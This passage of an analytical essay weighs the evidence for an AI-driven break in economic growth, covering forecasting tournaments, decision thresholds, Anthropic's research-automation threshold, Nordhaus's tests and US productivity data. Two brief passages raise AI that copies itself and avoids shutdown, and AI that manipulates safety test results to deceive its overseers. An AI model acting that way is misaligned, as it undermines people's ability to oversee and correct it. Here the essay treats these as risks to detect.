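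Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound when everyone agrees that a claim is improbable, but the two sides of the dispute over AI and growth disagree about which claim is improbable. Ramani and Wang apply a rule of this kind to the last century and a half, and on that record explosive growth is the extraordinary claim. Besiroglu, who gives a 65% chance of growth at ten times its usual rate once AI can do most human work, could answer that growth staying at 2% in such a world would be extraordinary. Both sides can invoke the rule because it takes the prior as given, so it can't settle who bears the burden of proof.

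It also encourages people to start from priors that are far too extreme. In the standard statistical models that Davidson examined, growth of 30% is more than 25 standard deviations from the average. Taken literally, that would mean almost no evidence could establish such growth. But suppose an economist gives a 5% chance that such models won't describe an economy with advanced AI, and a 20% chance of explosive growth if they don't. The prior is then 1%, and a likelihood ratio of 99 is enough for even odds. Nearly all of that 1% comes from doubt about the models. To justify a prior of one in a million, the economist would need to be almost certain that the models still apply, and that certainty would need very strong evidence.

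A ratio of 200 is a high standard, though it may be a reasonable one. If someone asks for "extraordinary evidence" without naming any observation that would qualify, they haven't set a standard, because nobody can meet it or fail it.

### A search for evidence that would close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt by a group of forecasters to name such observations together. They were debating a related question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The project brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were seriously concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff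 of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They looked above all for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change each side's forecast the most.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
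|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force in events | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups barely converged, and many participants did not attribute the small shift to the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They agreed on whether very capable AI would come this century but disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how fast.

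The search for cruxes did little better. The answer to one of the best questions would close, on average, about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly 5%. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes, though they often come up in arguments about AI.

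The 5% figure makes the deadlock look somewhat worse than it was, because it measures the gap in percentage points. A finding that raised the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would close only about 5% of the distance to 20%. But it would greatly reduce the evidence still needed, since getting to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 208 from 0.12% and only about 21 from 1.2%. The figure is also an average over possible answers, so a finding that both sides consider unlikely can score poorly as a crux and still change many minds if it occurs.

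Another reason not to expect much from a single question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, is that people who knew of a question that could settle their dispute would probably disagree less already. Several questions together might close more of the gap, but the organisers didn't ask how the answers were related, so nobody can simply add the effects.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about reference classes. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

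A reader of the summary suggested that this last difference comes with the position. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a departure from history bears the burden of proof and needs a theory to meet it. Another reader answered that forecasters shouldn't get credit for defending the harder side, as they might in a debating contest. This reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably is too.

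Both sides have a point. If an argument needs six steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 26%. But the sceptics distrusted arguments of this type in general, so they might well have remained unconvinced even if this one were sound. Their not changing their minds is therefore only modest evidence against it.

The record so far does not favour deferring to superforecasters about AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. These results give little reason to prefer either group's judgement, but some reason to think both groups' AI forecasts were too slow.

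The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement among them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

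The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Even such a success would be weak evidence about economic growth, because Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change allows for very fast progress in AI methods.

Survey numbers like these need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, noticed that one question had asked for predictions of other people's judgements, not ordinary probabilities.

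AI may eventually help with the estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. How well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, is less clear. Likelihood ratios depend on conditional forecasts because they compare how probable a finding would be with a break and without one. AI systems also have much less feedback to learn from on these forecasts, since only one of the two conditions will actually occur.

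### Acting before being convinced

Someone who thinks a break has a 5% chance expects normal growth but may still have good reason to prepare for a break. Let *L* be the loss from wrongly presuming normality and *C* the cost of wrongly presuming a break. If the probability of a break is *p*, carrying on as usual has an expected loss of *pL*, while preparing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Preparing is better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

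*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

A finance ministry might consider spending the proceeds of explosive growth in advance. If the growth doesn't come, the ministry has to borrow and then make painful cuts, at a cost of, say, $900 billion. If it budgets for 2% growth and growth does explode, the revenue still arrives, and the country loses perhaps $100 billion by waiting to spend it. The threshold for spending early is therefore 900/(900 + 100), so the ministry should budget for 2% growth until it is at least 90% sure of a break from the past pattern.

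A government might also be considering a $2 billion emergency plan for sudden mass unemployment. If AI doesn't break the pattern, the money is wasted. If it does and there is no plan, the country suffers $198 billion of harm that the plan would have prevented. The threshold for funding the plan is therefore a 2/(2 + 198), or 1%, chance of a break. An official who puts that chance at 5% should fund the plan and still use 2% growth in the budget. Both choices are consistent with the 5% estimate because the losses from being wrong differ between the two decisions.

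The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough *L* makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. *L* should include only the harm that the measure would actually prevent. If the emergency plan had a one in ten chance of working, *L* would fall to about $20 billion and the threshold would rise to 9%, so a 5% chance of a break would no longer justify the plan. A probability as small as one in a million is mostly guesswork, and the measure itself may carry equally remote risks of disaster. For example, restricting AI might delay a vaccine that the world turns out to need.

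A decision-maker can also look for more evidence before deciding. Suppose that preparing would waste $20 billion if no break came and would prevent $200 billion of harm if one did. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the probability of a break is above about 9%, so a government that puts it at 5% does nothing and has an expected loss of $10 billion. Now suppose a study would give a warning half the time if a break were coming and a tenth of the time if not. After a warning, the probability would be 21% and the government would prepare. Without one, it would be about 3% and the government would still do nothing. The study would reduce the expected loss to $6.9 billion, so it is worth up to $3.1 billion, but nothing if the result comes too late to act on.

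### A bar that rises with the measure

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask when the risks of AI would justify extraordinary government action. They reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly, as a normal technology would, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough for governments to stop companies from selling some products.

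Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their case for slow economic change doesn't carry over to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They instead base their view of misuse mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. So whatever the record of steam and electricity implies about growth, it does not set the default assumption for every question about AI.

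They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. Each of these features adds to *C* in the formula, so a measure with more of them needs stronger justification.

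Most of their other arguments are about *L*. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons are at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best. A ban that delays attackers by a few months prevents only a small part of the harm. Suppose a ban would waste $100 billion if the danger never came and would prevent $500 billion of harm if it worked permanently. The threshold is then 17%, but it rises to 67% if the delay prevents only a tenth of that harm.

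They prefer resilience, such as paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Much of this spending would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, so *C* is low and weak evidence is enough to justify it. They also give examples of governments that went too far. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

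The sliding bar for evidence is sensible, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't say what probability or kind of evidence would justify precaution, which they accept is sometimes warranted. Their preferred alternative also takes time and patient work, which they admit the US government has been bad at. If AI progress sped up sharply, a few months' delay might be worth more than they assume, because it would give defenders time to prepare.

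### A threshold that expectation can meet

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a more precise standard, although it governs the company's own precautions and not a government's. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also treats it as met if progress accelerates dramatically, which requires several things:

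- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The pace is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

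Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. The company notes that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

The words "expects" and "plausible" set a fairly low standard of proof. A strict rule would wait for a measured doubling and a demonstrated cause. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmark results reveal a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is already finished, so a safety decision based on those results comes too late to govern that research. Anthropic has told investors that it identified a significant past acceleration only after it had happened.

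Anthropic used the looser part of the rule in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10 before its shares went on sale, stated that the company had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

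Outsiders had reached similar conclusions from observed progress, though with less certainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, while agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, was more confident that the company had passed the threshold, based on METR's separate measurements of its progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

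Allowing expectations makes the rule faster but harder to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the published assessment. For outsiders, the determination is therefore more like the testimony of Laplace's witness than a measurement. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of making this statement when it was true and a 30% chance when it was false, the statement would have a likelihood ratio of three. Anthropic's motives are mixed, because a company selling shares has reason to make its technology seem to be advancing quickly but can also be sued for misleading investors.

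A low standard of proof is easier to defend here because Anthropic's planned response is fairly mild. The company says it will keep and analyse comprehensive records of its AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish reports that outsiders review. Reaching the threshold wouldn't commit the company to stop training models. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

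On Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, Anthropic's plan is precautionary but has neither of the other features, because the company is restricting itself and is not bypassing a legislature. Someone could consistently think Anthropic's forecast justifies better records but not an emergency ban. Anthropic suggests it might be sensible to use thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding responses.

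Once AI automates much of the research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind safety assessments, and they may be able to deceive the people who read it. Anthropic therefore recommends that the industry apply very high standards of evidence at that stage, including a careful check of whether AI systems could have manipulated the key results. If a system were equally likely to produce a reassuring test result whether or not it was dangerous, the result would have a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

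## Looking for a break in economic data

Figures on output, wages and investment are much harder for an AI company or AI system to manipulate than safety test results. Economists can also work out in advance what those figures should look like if a break is coming. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of this kind. He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly, and sets the threshold at 20% a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near but that his tests could give early warning of it. Nordhaus (2017), a draft with the same title, gives the full model and results, using data up to about 2015.

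### How steady progress could make growth accelerate

In the model, the economy makes one product from two inputs, labour and information capital, which means computers and software that get better every year. Nordhaus folds everything else into labour. Output then grows according to

growth of output = *c* × (growth in the amount of information capital + growth in its quality) + (1 − *c*) × growth of labour

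where *c* is the capital share. Suppose the workforce is constant and the amount and quality of information capital together grow by 12% a year. With a capital share of 30%, output grows by 3.6%. With a share of 80%, it grows by 9.6%.

Growth depends on what happens to the capital share as computing gets cheaper, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above one, firms buy so much more computing that they spend a growing share of their income on it, and the capital share rises towards 100%. If σ is below one, they spend a shrinking share on it, and output eventually grows only as fast as labour (the weak-link case). If σ is exactly one, the capital share stays constant and growth is steady.

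As the capital share approaches 100%, output becomes proportional to information capital, which the economy makes out of its own output. Leaving out wear and tear, growth is then

growth = *h* + *s* × (output / information capital)

where *h* is the yearly improvement in quality and *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. Better computers raise the output from each unit of capital every year, so the last term keeps rising and growth has no upper limit. Innovation never speeds up in this model. In his simulation, Nordhaus assumes a constant workforce, a steady 10% improvement a year and a σ of 1.25, and growth goes off his chart after about 70 years.

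In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when the capital share passes 80%. Information capital must by then be growing by 25% a year, with 10 percentage points from better quality and 15 from greater quantity. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, because total output is enormous, even though workers receive a tiny share of it.

Nordhaus anticipates the objection that steam and electricity also looked miraculous and never made people obsolete. He answers that they multiplied human work, while a singularity would replace the intelligence that makes human labour unique. He gives the example of an aircraft, where output per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots to one and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. He also considers the view that people will keep inventing new tasks as machines take the old ones. He replies that very intelligent machines would also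 do the automating, faster than anyone could invent new tasks. He calls all of this highly speculative.

The pilot example makes the difference look larger than it is for the economy as a whole. If each flight takes the work of 20 people, removing both pilots raises output per worker by 11%, and no improvement in the autopilot will raise it further. Output per worker becomes infinite only when machines have replaced the other 18 people as well. Nordhaus is right that no earlier technology could do that even in principle, but his σ is supposed to capture whether AI can.

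### Six tests and their results

| If a singularity is coming | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Close to one, and the data can't separate it from one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| The capital share rises | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
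| Capital rises faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It has, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains show up outside the computer industries | No broad rise | Negative |

The dates come from extending past trends until they reach 80%. The capital share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 points a year, which would bring it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

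Extending the capital share's trend in a straight line is a crude way to date an acceleration. In Nordhaus's simulation, information capital accumulates faster as growth rises, so the capital share would also rise faster, and his date would be too late. But some economists attribute much of the recorded rise in the capital share to housing and mismeasurement, and excluding that part would make the date later.

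Nordhaus also checked whether consumers might produce a boom by shifting their spending towards fast-improving products. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, they shifted slightly the other way, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. (In his model a shift in consumer demand could raise growth but never make it unlimited.)

Hanson discussed an early version of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*. He thought it set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better. Nordhaus's results are fairly strong evidence that a gradual takeover by information capital was not far advanced in 2015. They are much weaker evidence about an acceleration that begins with AI research inside a few companies, because it would barely show in national statistics until the resulting products spread.

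### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues follow twelve indicators for the United States, with monthly updates. They kept three of Nordhaus's tests: rising productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital.

The lab dropped σ because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of it. It dropped hidden productivity gains because the standard accounts leave them out by definition, though it plans to add a measure of its own. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio rises if each computer counts for more as it improves, but falls if every computer counts the same, since each one produces more every year.

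The additions include growth in output, energy use and electricity generation, and the real interest rate. Two others measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across its whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines without human labour.

To decide what counts as unusual, the lab simulates how each indicator would behave without a break. It fits a model to data from about 1997 to 2019, consisting of a straight trend and random fluctuations that fade over time as real ones do. It then generates many artificial histories from this model, refits the model to each to allow for error in the estimates, and simulates the years after 2019. In these simulations the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 trend value instead of continuing to rise or fall. The lab compares the indicator's actual average over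 the latest year with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and the 95th is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence.

| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
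| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; both supply-chain measures |
| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. A month earlier it had rated interest rates neutral, and Philip Trammell, one of the three researchers, wrote in the first version of the tracker that the macroeconomic data still showed little sign of rapid automation.

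Holding the trend flat after 2010 has a large effect on the ratings. For example, a share that had risen by half a point every year since 1997, and usually strayed about 3 points from its trend, would be 8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. That is 2.7 standard deviations, which would count as strong evidence even though its growth had not changed pace. The lab held the trend flat deliberately, because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence in itself. But it describes both indicators rated strong as continuing a historical upward trend. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence on whether generative AI has changed anything.

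### How many false alarms to expect

When there is no break, each indicator has a 5% chance of a strong rating by design, so twelve indicators would give an average of 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 strong ratings.

| Rating | Average number with no break | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 4 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 |

If the indicators were independent, at least one would be rated strong 46% of the time, and at least two would be 12% of the time. Six or more would be rated mild or better only about 2% of the time.

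The twelve indicators are not independent, however. Three of them measure computing equipment or software as a share of some kind of capital, and a year of fast output growth will usually raise labour productivity too. This overlap doesn't change the average of 0.6 strong ratings, but it makes them cluster. If all twelve indicators were copies of one another, there would be no strong ratings 95% of the time and twelve the other 5%. The flat trend further raises the false-alarm rate for any indicator that was already rising. The 2% figure is therefore far too low, and the July readings are only weak evidence of a break.

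Frequent checking also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each year's reading were independent, a single indicator would have a 40% chance of at least one strong rating over ten years even if no break had occurred. It would be sensible to wait for several strong ratings that last before concluding that a break has occurred, especially among the growth indicators, which are all still neutral.

### How long a change in growth takes to show

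Growth itself is the most direct test, but recessions and recoveries make it noisy. Suppose growth averages 2% and varies by 2 percentage points from year to year (one standard deviation), with each year independent of the others. The average over *n* years varies by only 2/√*n*. An economist who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would announce a rise when the average is more than 1.64 times this amount above 2%. To have an 80% chance of crossing that line, the true rise has to be another 0.84 times this amount larger. This gives

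years needed = (2.49 × yearly variation / rise in growth)²

| Growth rises from 2% to | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | About 2,500 |
| 2.5% | 99 |
| 3% | 25 |
| 4% | 6 |
| 10% | Less than one |

The Congressional Budget Office attributes 0.1 percentage points of annual growth to AI, an effect too small to confirm from the growth rate alone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a wider range of effects through 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, which would take about a century to detect. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth of 15% a year would be obvious at once.

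The calculation assumes a sudden jump in growth. If growth instead rose by half a point every year, the same test would take seven years to detect the change, and growth would by then be 5.5%. If an economist could remove half of the yearly variation, for instance by adjusting for the business cycle, detection would take a quarter of the time, or about six years for the rise from 2% to 3%.

These waiting times favour neither side. Ordinary growth through 2030 would refute the extreme scenario but wouldn't show whether AI was adding half a percentage point to growth or nothing.

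### The dispute over American productivity

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports why Brynjolfsson said in February 2026 that the take-off in productivity was finally visible. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. More output from about the same number of workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the past decade. He thought the country was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve for a "harvest phase", but said several more periods of growth were needed to confirm a trend.

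The arithmetic shows that productivity rose, but not why. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a different explanation. During the pandemic, many firms kept workers they didn't need because they expected demand to return. Since 2022 they have been reducing that surplus, so hours worked have grown more slowly while output has grown about as fast as before. Suppose a firm makes 100 units with 10 people when 9 would be enough. When one leaves, output per worker rises by 11% without any new technology.

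Luck supports this by comparing industries. Those that held on to the most workers through 2021 later had the largest slowdown in hours worked. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut back on labour or which became more productive. He also cites the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% to 5% a year.

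This is better evidence about causes than Brynjolfsson's, but it has gaps. The industry figures end in 2024, before AI agents could do much. Luck also writes that hours are falling, but official figures for nonfarm businesses show them rising slightly, by 0.4% in 2025 and 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. And because a firm can shed a surplus worker only once, the longer productivity keeps growing at this pace, the less of that growth a surplus from 2021 can explain.

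Productivity has kept growing so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, reports a 2.4% rise over the year to the third quarter.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

In the third quarter alone, US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the first estimate of 3.6%. The 1.3-point revision is larger than the whole acceleration under dispute, which is a good reason to ignore single quarters.

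American productivity growth has been 0.8 percentage points faster than in the sluggish 2010s. If growth varies by 2 points a year, as in the earlier calculation, a run this good over nearly seven years would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Growth is barely above its average for the whole period since 1947, so Brynjolfsson and Luck are arguing about why it has returned to normal.

Most economists who have looked for AI's part in the productivity pickup find a small one. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from a Chinese business news service. He expects future productivity growth of about 2.5%, up from 1.5%, and not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. He estimates that perhaps a tenth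 of firms have learned to use AI well, while some others have become less productive because they pay people to experiment with it. Federal Reserve staff reach a similar view of the past in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

Software in general has done more for productivity. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Software Eating the World?* that making and using software accounts for about half of recent American productivity growth. Industries that produce software make up about 6% of the economy outside farming, yet they contributed over 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity. The acceleration began in 2017, so chatbots can't have started it, but it suggests that Luck's surplus workers are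 not the whole explanation.

The labour share may be the most interesting figure in the December release. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling labour share, but so do other explanations, such as firms using market power to raise their profits. Non-financial companies' profits per unit of output rose by nearly 19% over the year, which is compatible with both explanations.

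### What interest rates imply about expectations

Financial markets, unlike productivity figures, reflect what people expect as well as what has already happened. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if people believed explosive growth was close, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. The same is true of someone who expects AI to kill everyone, since they would never get to spend their savings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added real interest rates to its tracker partly because people who expect to be richer save less. It also expects investment in very productive machines to push rates up directly.

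We can estimate the size of the effect for a saver who values an extra dollar half as much when they are twice as rich, and whose income grows in line with output. If output normally grows 2% a year, a 10% chance that it will grow 30% a year during the last three years of a ten-year bond raises the bond's yearly interest rate by about half a percentage point. A 50% chance raises it by about three points.

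The tracker's ten-year real rate is somewhat high but not clearly outside its historical range. This is good evidence that investors as a group don't give explosive growth within the decade a 50% chance. It is much weaker evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance, because government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move rates by half a point. Ten-year rates also provide almost no evidence about what investors expect in the 2040s.

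The argument has other weak points. People who fear that AI will make their labour worthless might save more so that they own some capital before it happens, and that would lower rates. Markets also reveal only what investors believe. If bond traders haven't thought much about AI that does research, low rates don't reflect a considered forecast about it.

### What AI investment implies

Technology companies have certainly thought about AI, whereas bond traders may not have. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) tries to infer the companies' beliefs from how much they spend.

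| Year | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

At its peak in the late 1990s, the boom in telecommunications investment reached about 1.5% of output.

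In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of capital a sector wants is proportional to its productivity. A company that expects its servers to earn three times as much will want about three times as many, and its yearly spending will rise even more steeply while it builds up that stock. Assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even, Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI's productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending planned through 2027.

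That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to total output growth by 2030. They then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of occurring in each of two years. AI's productivity would then have a one in four chance of ending up at 2.7 times its starting level, a one in two chance of 7.3 times, and a one in four chance of about 20 times. In the most extreme scenario, output grows by an extra 58 percentage points by 2030. Spread over four years, that is about 12 points a year, which would break the historical pattern by a wide margin but still fall short of explosive growth.

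Only the factor of 2.7 comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, in line with the wide range of industry forecasts, so the 58 points are mostly an assumption about the future. The 2.7 also depends on companies breaking even. Telecommunications companies in the 1990s also spent as if demand would justify it, and many went bankrupt. A company may also invest mainly to stop a rival from taking its customers, which can be rational for the company without adding much to total output. The 2027 figures are the economists' own estimates, since no company had given formal guidance for that year.

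The five companies' spending is still hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will hardly matter, and equally hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's GATE model. GATE implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and the five companies spent about 1.5% of that.

Wachter and Wachter also weaken the argument from interest rates. In their model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Nobody knows whether the further jumps will come, so cautious investors still want safe bonds in case they don't, which holds the rate down. The extra return that investors require from shares rises by about three points. A modest interest rate is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of a break, as long as investors are unsure whether it will happen.

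### AI that the statistics miss

All of these tests depend on statisticians recording AI properly, but the national accounts have no separate entry for it. Bontadini and colleagues describe AI as a bundle of software, data and computing power. They recommend tracking the share of income that goes to owners of AI capital and how fast the cost of using AI falls, which indicates how quickly its producers are improving it. Together, these measures help to estimate σ. If the cost of AI halves relative to wages, AI's income relative to labour's rises by 41% when σ is 1.5 and falls by 29% when σ is 0.5.

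Bontadini and colleagues find three measurement problems. Most firms rent AI through the cloud, and the national accounts treat a subscription as a running cost, like paper or electricity. If a hospital buys a server, statisticians record investment by the hospital. If it rents the same computing power, the capital and much of the income from it appear in the software industry. AI can then seem confined to technology companies when it is spreading elsewhere, which is a problem for any test that compares industries. The accounts also treat some of what companies spend on building AI capacity as a running cost, so they understate total investment.

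Official price indexes also miss many quality improvements. If a chatbot still costs $20 a month but has become twice as useful, its real price has halved, though the index may show no change. This has a limited effect on measured growth as long as people spend little on AI. If households spent 0.2% of national output on AI services and statisticians missed a doubling of quality every year, measured annual growth would be about 0.2 points too low. Nordhaus noted in discussing his sixth test that when a firm uses AI to make something else, unrecorded improvements in the AI still show up as higher productivity in making the firm's own product. Errors of this kind, like the uncounted investment behind the J-curve, could hide a modest gain from AI but not a break.

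The hardest problem to correct is that a few companies account for most investment in advanced AI. If they replace labour with computing, the national capital share, or software's share of business assets, could rise almost entirely because of them, and the whole economy may appear to be making the same change. Separating these companies from the rest would require company-level data, which economists have yet to link to the national accounts.

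Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental price index that adjusts for what the best AI models can do. On its own, the index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms respond to cheaper AI are less encouraging. These estimates are consistent with an economy in which firms have not yet reorganised enough to benefit and weak links hold back the gains.

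## What AI capabilities and AI-assisted research show

A speed-up inside AI companies would show up in national statistics only after the resulting products had spread to other industries. Earlier evidence has to come from what AI systems can do and how quickly their developers improve them. It takes about 25 years to confirm a rise in economic growth from 2% to 3%, but a company can measure a change in its own rate of progress within a year or so. But such measurements track progress in software, and the default assumption is about the whole economy.

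### AI that improves AI

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so a technology that speeds up its own improvement is not new. People who call AI different usually mean that it could replace the engineers. Better AI would then do more research, which would produce better AI, and progress would no longer depend on how many researchers a company could hire.

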